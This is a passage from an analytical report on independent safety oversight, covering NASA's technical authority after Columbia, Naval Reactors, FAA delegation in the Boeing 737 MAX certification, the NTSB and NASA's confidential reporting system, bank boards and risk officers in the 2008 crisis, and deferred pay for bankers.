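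- The office responsible for how the shuttle's parts work together should cover the whole vehicle, including the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew.

In support of the first recommendation, the board wrote that both SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors separate technical authority from program management. But a month earlier, NASA's benchmarking team had concluded that Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. Project officers and technical experts at Naval Reactors all report to one director. In a 2000 statement to the Senate, the director also listed procurement and financial management among his responsibilities.

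The benchmarking team's account seems more reliable, because an official from Naval Reactors had checked it. In DOE's transcript of an October 2003 hearing, a speaker explaining the idea of separation said that it had worked well in the Navy, "particularly with their SUBSAFE issues". NASA was therefore mostly trying to copy SUBSAFE.

In the board's other model, the checker was more clearly separate from the operator. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, checks rockets for the US Air Force and sends it a formal letter when one is ready to launch. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets that went through this process, against 14.6% for commercial launches, but it did not adjust for differences between the two groups, such as how new the rockets were.

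### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated that authority to named experts called warrant holders, a term the Navy also used. Three covered the shuttle's orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, a fourth covered the International Space Station, and others covered engineering disciplines across the agency. They did not report to program managers, and headquarters paid for their work from a common pool. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as a program manager, and if the two disagreed, they could take the dispute to headquarters.

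There are some signs that the warrant holders did more than approve what managers wanted. In Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), which described their work before the first flight after the accident, the chairman of the shuttle's mission management team praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation", while others complained privately about how long it was taking. The shuttle Discovery flew that July and lost another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter, and NASA then suspended shuttle flights again.

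The system lasted about a year in this form. Michael Griffin, who had become head of NASA shortly before Discovery's flight, moved technical authority into the existing engineering departments at the space centres and gave each project a chief engineer. NASA began phasing out the warrants. Some engineers now did a project's technical work and also held authority over its requirements, an overlap the original design had tried to avoid.

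However, Griffin did not let program managers set their own safety requirements. He wanted three separate signatures before a flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager would certify that the project met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager had complied. The three lines of command met only in Griffin's office. *NASA's Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later version, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, as carrying out the board's recommendation.

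The new arrangement faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching Discovery because foam from one part of the fuel tank might still break off and damage the shuttle. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was too damaged to return. Discovery landed safely in July, although one safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. The reforms seem to have made dissent easier, since both officials put their objections on record before the flight, something the safety staff had not done during Columbia's last mission.

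### What explains the Navy's record

If Naval Reactors judges risk well, it does so without separating the people who build reactors from the people who judge their risk. It is hard to tell whether this structure is the reason, because no other organisation has run similar reactors under a different structure and otherwise similar conditions.

Civilian power stations, which have a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, offer a rough comparison. By 2003 they had had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in a little under 3,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy's 5,400 reactor-years would have produced about two such accidents on average, with roughly a one-in-six chance of none. The Navy's record is better, but not by enough to show that its structure is safer than the civilian one. The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, so naval reactors are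 not inherently safe, but Soviet submarines differed from American ones in design, construction and training as well as oversight.

The technology also helps keep naval reactors safe. NASA's team noted that the reactors have large safety margins and give operators time to respond, whereas a failure on the shuttle could destroy it quickly. The Naval Reactors program had also built 27 reactor designs over half a century and avoided changing them without a clear benefit. Good organisation may have produced these cautious designs, but copying the organisation would not give NASA the same margins.

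Incentives may matter more than either. Naval Reactors has no shareholders and no competitor for the Navy's business. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), Edward Beach, a submarine captain who worked with Rickover, recalls that Rickover had made many enemies and knew that even a small accident would give them an excuse to get rid of him. Rickover's self-interest therefore favoured caution, and any motivated reasoning would have led him to look for faults. The head of a company racing a rival to market has the opposite incentive, so it is riskier to let the same people build a system and judge its safety there. The same concern arises in civil aviation, where regulators let manufacturers' employees approve parts of their own designs.

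Beach's account is hard to reconcile with the official picture of a program that welcomes dissent. He describes Rickover's methods as power, invective and fear, and says that people called the site representatives "Rickover's spies". The culture may have changed after 1982, or the official accounts may describe it too favorably. Outsiders have little chance to find out, because most of the technical requirements are secret and regular outside review of reactor safety is mainly limited to new designs, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines. However, Congress's auditors examined the program's laboratories and sites for 14 months in the early 1990s, with full access to staff and records, and found no significant deficiencies.

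Some lapses have become public since then. In 2007 sailors on the submarine Hampton skipped daily checks on the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water and forged the records. An inspection uncovered this, and the Navy removed the captain. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on the exam to qualify as instructors. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy moved to expel at least 34 people. Neither case led to a reactor accident. The Charleston case is more worrying for a program that relies so heavily on personal responsibility, because years of audits had missed the cheating and the Navy learned of it only because a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

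## The Boeing 737 MAX and independent safety reporting in aviation

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking. The FAA has delegated this work for more than 50 years, partly because its staff is small and partly because the people who best understand a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

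In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of how the FAA certified the design. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and chose which emails to quote knowing how the aircraft had failed. But the emails date from before the crashes, so they are good evidence of what Boeing's engineers knew at the time.

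### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets each rule. An authorised representative, a company employee acting for the FAA, then examines the tests and analyses and decides whether the design complies. The FAA is supposed to have its own engineers review novel and safety-critical features. The FAA then certifies the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let the company issue.

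The FAA used to appoint each representative, who reported to a contact at the agency. Since the FAA changed the system in 2005, Boeing has chosen and managed its own representatives. By 2019 it had about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers. Boeing managers handled communication between the two groups, partly to limit how many questions reached the FAA's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

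Judged by the five features of independence, the representatives had good access to information and could refuse to approve a design. But Boeing appointed and paid them, so they depended on the organization they were checking, much as NASA's safety staff did before the Columbia accident. They also had little freedom to raise concerns outside the company. Their share of the work grew as the MAX neared completion, with the FAA delegating 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

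### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS responded to a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

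In judging the risk of MCAS activating by mistake, Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption, a false activation was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Rating it "catastrophic", meaning likely to kill several people, would have forced a redesign, because under FAA guidance, no single failure should have catastrophic results.

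Boeing had evidence against this assumption by November 2012. In simulator tests, one pilot reacted in about four seconds with a colleague's help, but another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The engineer who reported this asked whether the team should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Two pilots are too few to show how often crews would fail, but the result was a good reason to test more. Boeing instead repeated the ten-second figure in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives saw these documents. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no sign that any of them did.

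There was little evidence for the four-second figure. A panel of international regulators later looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times and found none. Boeing had also tested the stabiliser movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, so its pilots had an easier problem to diagnose than a crew would face in a real failure.

Test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and on 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a new version of MCAS that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. One of the managers, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so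 slowly.

Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about the change. The agency's test pilots did know, but they did not tell the offices responsible for training and safety analysis. In December 2016 and January 2017, the FAA delegated approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

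### Who could have objected

Several Boeing engineers asked the right questions, and at least one of them was an authorised representative.

| Date | Question or concern | Response inside Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Should the team assume that some pilots will react too slowly? | Boeing kept a rating that did not require a second sensor |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
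| June 2016 | What does MCAS do with a faulty reading? | A colleague replied, wrongly, that it shuts down immediately |
| June 2016 | Is it a safety issue that MCAS repeatedly fights the pilot? | A colleague thought not, though the pilot could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position |

A meeting on 22 June 2016 settled the last two questions with a small adjustment to MCAS and a decision that the possibility of a faulty sensor did not justify a redesign. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March.

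Boeing had a large financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor feature. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed, with the concurrence of an authorised representative, to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

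The 2013 decision was deliberate, whatever the participants believed about safety. The replies in June 2016 look more like motivated reasoning or ordinary error, since an engineer who writes to a colleague that the system will shut itself down probably believes it. The House committee said it was difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone. Engineers on any large project raise many concerns that turn out not to matter, and anyone who searches 600,000 pages after a crash will find the ones that did. The bigger failing was that people working to Boeing's schedule settled each of these questions, and nobody referred them to someone without a stake in the answer.

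Reporting safety concerns to the FAA might not have been enough. Its managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on the 787's lightning protection. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the agency's wider safety staff took part.

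Boeing had surveyed its representatives about pressure in November 2016. BloombergQuint noted that the survey covered several airliners, not just the MAX, and that an individual gave it to Congress outside Boeing's formal handover of documents. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. More than 80% were confident that they could address concerns about pressure, according to Business Insider. These answers are compatible, because someone can feel able to resist obvious pressure and still not notice a bias in their own judgment.

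### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the representatives a company selects and review the assumptions behind a novel feature before delegating its certification. The law also protects representatives from interference by their managers, though the company still pays them.

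Early results were poor. The FAA surveyed Boeing's staff between May and July 2021, and 35% of those interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). The 2016 survey asked different questions, so comparing the two percentages cannot show whether pressure had fallen.

The law also created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Review Panel, named after the FAA's delegation programme. It reported in February 2024, seven weeks after the plug in an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The reviewers examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews and meetings, according to NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’*. They did not find evidence that Boeing's commitment to safety matched its own descriptions of it. Koenig (2024) reported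 that employees who check the company's planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. The reviewers credited Boeing with reorganising how it managed its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but warned that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs.

The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Pressure in the factories continued. In Boeing's May 2024 survey of about 2,100 workers, fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards (Gulf News, *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*).

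Boeing has nevertheless regained most of the authority it lost. The FAA stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could certify all of these aircraft from the following week, because Boeing's inspectors and the government's had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*).

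Alternating the inspectors was a sensible test, and few safeguards in any industry have been tested this way. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results and may be less careful once the comparison ends. The test also covered only the final check of aircraft before delivery, so it provides no evidence about whether Boeing's representatives would now judge a design like MCAS more objectively.

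### Accident investigators who do not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It does not write rules, certify aircraft or promote the industry. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them and Congress funds the board. Its investigators can demand evidence, and they publish what they find. The board is therefore very strong on four of the five features. It lacks the fifth, the power to stop something, because it can only make recommendations.

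That weakness has led to deaths. In June 1972 a DC-10 lost a cargo door over Ontario, and its pilots managed to land. Within a month the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, ask airlines to modify the door rather than making the recommended changes compulsory. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost the same door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The following year Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, but did not give the board power to enforce its recommendations.

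The NTSB's independence matters most when an accident has two possible explanations and one is cheaper for the manufacturer. After a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that a startled pilot might have held down the wrong rudder pedal. After investigating for more than four years, the NTSB concluded that a valve had probably jammed and moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned rudder control system. This is good evidence that the NTSB's finding changed the FAA's decision, although the FAA had already begun requiring new valves during the investigation.

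The NTSB does not certify aircraft, so it can also fault the regulator. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, it faulted Boeing's safety assessment and the FAA for not noticing what the assessment left out. When the FAA reviewed its own handling of MCAS after the Lion Air crash, it looked at whether Boeing had complied with the rules. Its draft report found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach. The NTSB instead examined whether Boeing's assumptions were true, and found that the crews on three flights where MCAS misfired had all responded differently from what Boeing assumed.

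Recipients of the NTSB's recommendations have adopted more than 80% of them, by the board's own count. Some would have made the changes anyway, so this figure overstates the board's influence. The board's investigators rely on manufacturers and airlines for technical help in gathering evidence. RAND researchers who reviewed the board in the late 1990s warned that this gave companies facing lawsuits a chance to influence the findings.

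### Confidential reports to NASA

Accident investigators usually start work after people have died, but the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

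The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts read each report and may telephone the author for details. They remove the names before adding the report to a public database, and send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if it is reported within ten days, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders.

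The reporting system has received about two million reports, which is strong evidence that what people will admit depends on who receives the report. NASA researchers found in 1981 that more than 70% of the early reports involved a failure to pass information between people, and this work contributed to the training that now teaches crews to speak up and cross-check each other. The system's effect on accidents is harder to measure because the reports are voluntary, so a rise in one type may mean only that more people are reporting it.

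NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System did not prevent the second MAX crash. In November 2018, after the Lion Air accident, several American pilots filed reports about the aircraft. One captain called the flight manual "almost criminally insufficient". Two other pilots reported that the nose dropped just after they engaged the autopilot. This was probably a different fault, because MCAS works only when the autopilot is off. NASA could pass on such complaints but could not ground an aircraft. The system mainly serves people who operate aircraft, so a Boeing engineer worried about a sensor in 2015 would have had to raise the concern with the company or go directly to the FAA.

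### Did flying become safer because of accidents?

Flying may have become safer simply because early airliners crashed often enough for engineers to learn what was wrong with them. The timing partly supports this, since the accident rate for commercial jets fell steeply in the 1960s, before Congress made the NTSB fully independent and before NASA collected any safety reports. Better engines, flight simulators and instruments that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground also account for much of the improvement.

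However, people survived earlier incidents involving the door that failed over Ontario, the approach to Dulles and MCAS, and those incidents could have served as warnings. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to disable it. The captain recorded some of the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had saved the flight by using switches to disable MCAS, so the next crew did not know this. Frequent failures help prevent accidents only if someone collects reports of them and someone else has to act on those reports.

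Private flying in the United States has the same accident investigators, reporting system and regulator as the airlines, and many more accidents to learn from, with around 200 fatal ones a year. Yet its safety has improved far more slowly, probably because the lessons are harder to put into practice. The FAA can order a few dozen airlines to buy equipment and retrain their crews, and the airlines can afford it, but it has much less control over hundreds of thousands of private pilots.

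Airlines now have so few accidents that they have to learn mainly from near misses. US carriers had one passenger death in about 90 million flights over the decade before 2019. Incident reporting laws for AI rest on the same hope of learning from near misses, but a new aircraft design has no history of them to study. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

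## Independent directors and chief risk officers in the 2008 banking crisis

A bank's executives decide how much risk to take, normally without outside approval for each loan or trade. The board of directors is the main check on them inside the company.

A bank's independent directors are board members who are not employees and have no material business tie to the bank. They should question the executives' plans and replace a chief executive who takes reckless risks. In many banks, a few directors sit on a risk committee, which reviews the bank's risk limits and checks whether the bank keeps to them. The committee gets much of its information from the chief risk officer, the executive who oversees the bank's risks and usually heads the second line in the three lines model.

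The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 is a useful test of independent directors and chief risk officers because it hurt some banks far more than others. By January 2008, Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit), while JP Morgan Chase had lost $1.3 billion. In Switzerland, UBS had lost $13.5 billion and Credit Suisse $1 billion. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, point out that the state of the economy cannot explain such differences between banks in the same country. They and other researchers therefore compared banks' boards at the end of 2006 with how the banks fared afterwards.

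### Why directors may not correct the executives

Independent directors work part-time. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, found that the risk committees of larger US banks met about four times on average in 2006. At a typical bank in the sample, more than half the directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office. At three quarters of the banks, the chief executive also chaired the board.

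Directors also depend on management for information. Accounting rules govern how a bank reports its profits, but no standard rules cover forward-looking measures such as value at risk, which estimates the loss a bank will exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. A director who doubts the estimate usually has to ask the people who produced it.

Even a well-informed director with plenty of time may not want the bank to take less risk. Directors answer mainly to shareholders, who can profit from an investment that loses money on average. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and owes its depositors $95 million, which leaves $5 million for shareholders. It can make an investment that is equally likely to raise its assets to $110 million or cut them to $88 million, an average loss of $1 million. Shareholders do not have to cover the bank's debts, so they end up with either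 $15 million or nothing, an average of $7.5 million. If the investment fails, the depositors or the government that insures them lose $7 million.

Lenders normally charge a reckless borrower more, but insured depositors have little reason to charge a reckless bank more. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) explain in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* that shareholders of a bank with government guarantees may therefore want directors who encourage risk. Such directors can judge the danger without bias and still approve the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to address a similar problem with unusual boards.

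### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive knows what the chief executive wants. Aebi and colleagues tested whether this mattered for shareholders' returns at 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with a risk officer among their top executives did no better than others.

For 85 larger banks, the researchers also recorded whom the chief risk officer reported to. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 to 39 percentage points higher than banks with neither reporting line, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower. Profits followed the same pattern. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives pursue growth, partly because it raises their pay and prestige, and may therefore give risk too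 little attention.

However, only seven of the 85 risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. The two groups' returns also differed by more than 50 percentage points after adjustment, in a sample where the average bank lost 26%, and the reporting line is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Banks that gave their risk officer direct access to the board may also have had more cautious executives or safer businesses.

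*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) uses an index to measure the strength of a bank's whole risk function. A bank scores higher if, for example, its chief risk officer is a senior executive whose pay is high relative to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee has experienced members and meets often. US banking groups that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better shareholder returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days.

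In a 2010 draft covering the 74 largest listed banking groups, Ellul and Yerramilli found that those with high scores for their risk functions in 2006 held fewer private-label mortgage securities before the crisis. These securities are bundles of home loans without the backing of a government agency or a government-sponsored company, and they caused large losses in the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the same groups from 2000 to 2008 and found that stronger risk functions were associated with lower risk, even after adjusting for permanent differences between the groups. A long-standing culture of caution therefore cannot explain the whole result, although the association could still arise if new chief executives strengthened the risk function and cut risk at the same time.

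### Independent boards and the cost of safety

Erkens and colleagues studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent, a loose definition that includes a lawyer who does other work for the bank. Firms whose boards were more independent had worse stock returns from January 2007 to September 2008.

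Firms with more independent boards had worse returns during the crisis, but Erkens and colleagues found no sign that these firms had taken more risk beforehand. Instead, the firms had raised more money during the crisis by selling new shares. When the researchers left out every firm that had raised capital this way, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant.

Raising new capital can make a bank safer but its existing shareholders poorer. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has made its risky investment and, before the outcome is known, sells $7 million of new shares and keeps the cash. If the investment fails, the bank will have $95 million, exactly enough to repay its depositors. All the shares together are worth $11 million on average, because they will end up worth either $22 million or nothing. The new shareholders will pay $7 million only for shares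 worth that much, so the original shareholders are left with $4 million instead of $7.5 million.

Market prices moved much as one would expect from this example. In the three days around a firm's announcement that it would sell new shares, its share price and the cost of insuring its debt against default both tended to fall. Firms that raised more capital were also less likely to leave the stock exchange during the crisis than firms that had performed similarly beforehand but raised less.

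Independent directors may therefore have pushed executives towards a safer decision that shareholders disliked, although none of these researchers had records of what directors said in meetings. If so, the directors acted only after the losses had begun. The data contain no evidence that they restrained risk while business was good.

Yeh, Chung and Liu reached a more favourable conclusion in *Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch*, which looked at committees instead of whole boards. They studied the largest listed financial institutions in eight countries from 2005 to 2008. Institutions with more independent directors on their audit and risk committees tended to have better returns and profits in the crisis years, but independence on the pay and nominating committees made no clear difference. This is plausible because audit and risk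 committees examine the figures that other directors rely on.

The comparison is weak, however, because most of these committees were almost entirely independent. On average, independent directors held 97% of the seats on audit committees and 90% on risk committees. France was the main exception, at about half for both, and French institutions also had the worst average stock returns of the eight countries in 2007 and 2008. The main analysis did not adjust for country, so Yeh and colleagues may partly have measured the difference between France and the other seven countries.

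### Whether directors changed after the crisis

After the crisis, regulators told bank directors to consider depositors and taxpayers as well as shareholders. In *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change*, Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey tested whether independent directors became more cautious, using data from 262 large banks in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014.

One of their measures was the Z-score, which shows how far a bank is from insolvency. It is the sum of the bank's return on assets and its equity as a share of assets, divided by the volatility of the return. A bank with a 1% return, 7% equity and volatility of 1% scores 8, so its return would have to fall by eight times its volatility to wipe out the equity. The researchers also used the volatility of each bank's share price and the size of its worst daily falls.

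Adding independent directors was not associated with any change in a bank's risk up to 2009, but was associated with lower risk on every measure after that. The reduction in overall risk, however, appeared only among the 54 banks that had received government capital in the crisis. Among the other banks, those with more independent boards built up more capital after 2009, but their overall risk was no lower.

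Vallascas and colleagues think that directors of the rescued banks changed their behavior because regulators and the press were watching those banks closely. That would fit the experiments in which some kinds of accountability improved judgment. But supervisors may have pressed the rescued banks both to appoint independent directors and to cut risk, in which case the directors may have contributed little.

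### Directors who understood finance

Many critics blamed the crisis, with some basis, on directors who did not understand what their banks were buying. Minton and colleagues examined US banks with more than $1 billion in assets and counted an independent director as a financial expert if, for example, they had worked in a financial firm, run another company's finances or taught finance. Only 22% of independent directors qualified in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the banks had no independent director who qualified.

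Yet the banks with more experts took more risk. Their share prices were more volatile before the crisis, and the larger ones held less capital to absorb losses. Shareholders did well out of this in 2006 and badly afterwards. In 2007 and 2008 the average bank's shares fell by 40%, and a one standard deviation increase in the proportion of experts was associated with a further fall of about 5 percentage points. Adjusting for property lending and similar exposures removed this link in the full sample, but it persisted among the larger banks.

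Minton and colleagues caution that banks that wanted to take more risk may have appointed more financiers. Their results still count against the idea that ignorance was the main problem. Aebi and colleagues, who counted only directors with experience as executives in banking or insurance, also found that banks with more of these directors on their boards tended to have worse returns in the crisis. Expert directors may have understood the risks well enough to see how shareholders could profit from them. They may also have shared the executives' confidence because they had built their careers in the same industry.

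### Risk committees required by law

In July 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required publicly traded bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Legislators seem to have assumed that these committees would prevent excessive risk, but there was little evidence for that at the time.

One sample included 61 banks that were already above that size in 2006, and 24 of them had such a committee. During the crisis, those 24 had no less volatile shares and no lower levels of bad loans than the rest. Aebi and colleagues similarly found no benefit from simply having a committee. When they accounted for how often committees met, each extra meeting a year was associated with returns about 5 percentage points higher. On their estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without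 one. Only about 20 banks in that analysis had a committee, so this threshold is imprecise, but committees that met infrequently seem to have offered little protection.

The law made a better test possible because it required risk committees at banks that had chosen not to have them. Banks that set one up in 2010 or later showed no fall in risk by 2018. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024) also found no reduction when they compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold, which should be similar apart from the legal requirement. This comparison became less informative over time because 54% of the banks below the threshold had a risk committee by 2018. It cannot rule out a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that requiring a committee makes a bank much safer.

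Banks that had set up committees before 2010, presumably by choice, did better if the members had relevant expertise. Where half the members had risk or finance experience, bad loans were about 0.25 percentage points lower, as a share of assets, than where none did. That is a large difference, because bad loans averaged only 0.5% of assets in 2006 at banks with committees. At banks that formed committees after the law passed, more expertise was instead associated with higher loan losses and higher profits.

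In interviews in 2017, the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees said they commonly spoke to the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, which gave them at least one source of information that the chief executive did not control. But regulatory requirements took up about half of the committees' meeting time. Chairs at these banks and a few other financial firms also rated how often their committee disagreed with management about risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, and the average was 1.7. This could mean that managers settled problems with the committee early or that the committee seldom challenged them, and the chairs were not well placed to say which because they were describing their own work.

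### Whether independence or expertise mattered more

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from treating a bank's stock return as a measure of its safety. The results are more consistent when risk, returns and public rescues are considered separately.

| Board had more | Risk before the crisis | Stock returns in the crisis | Public rescue money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Lower (Minton and colleagues) or no different (Erkens and colleagues; Vallascas and colleagues) | Worse (Erkens and colleagues; Aebi and colleagues in most tests) or mixed (Minton and colleagues) | More likely to receive it (Minton and colleagues) and received more (Vallascas and colleagues) |
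| Financial experts | Higher (Minton and colleagues) | Worse, especially at larger banks (Minton and colleagues) | No clear link (Minton and colleagues) |

The rescue figures are hard to interpret, since a bank might have taken public money because it was failing or because the money was cheap. Minton and colleagues add that the government may have favoured banks with independent boards.

The other difficulty is that banks choose their own boards. Large, complex banks with thin capital were more likely to set up a risk committee before the law required it, so a simple comparison can make the committees look useless when banks created them in response to danger. Such a comparison can also overstate the effect of strong risk officers if cautious executives appoint them and would have avoided the worst investments anyway.

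The best-supported finding is that having a risk committee does not by itself reliably make a bank safer. This held during the crisis and at the banks that Congress later required to have one. Ellul and Yerramilli provide the best evidence that some safeguards did help, because they found differences in the assets banks had bought before the crisis and followed the same banks over time. However, their index combines several features, so it cannot show whether the benefit came from the risk officer's status, the reporting line or the committee.

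Expertise seems to have mattered more than formal independence, but it did not always reduce risk. Experts on the full board, where directors weigh risk against profit for shareholders, were associated with more risk, while experts on risk committees that banks had chosen to create were associated with fewer bad loans. A bank that wants experts to restrain risk probably has to make finding danger their job and let them go to the board without going through the chief executive.

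## Deferred pay and clawbacks for bankers and risk staff

A bank normally sets bonuses once a year, but a bad loan may take several years to cause a loss. Before the 2008 crisis, a banker could earn a bonus from a deal and spend it before anyone knew whether the deal was sound. Pay rules are meant to make bankers less keen to propose bad deals, so that fewer reach the boards and chief risk officers whose job is to stop them.

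Most of today's pay rules follow the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The Forum, a group of national financial authorities that soon became the Financial Stability Board, concluded that bonuses for short-term profit had contributed to the financial crisis. It wanted banks to spread bonuses over as many years as the risks last, and to reduce the bonuses if things went wrong.

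Deferral means paying a bonus years after the work that earned it. Malus means cancelling a deferred bonus before the banker receives it, and clawback means taking back a bonus after it has been paid. Malus is much easier because the bank still holds the money. The bank may have to sue to claw back a bonus, and the banker may have already spent it.

The board of Wells Fargo, an American bank, used both deferred pay and clawbacks. Staff had opened huge numbers of accounts customers had not requested, because managers set them impossible sales targets. After regulators fined the bank in September 2016, the board cancelled about $41 million of shares that the chief executive, John Stumpf, had not yet received. The following April it clawed back another $28 million from him. The Los Angeles Times had reported the sales pressure and false accounts in December 2013, but the threat of losing this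 money did not lead Stumpf to stop the practice before the fine.

### What a longer wait adds and what it costs

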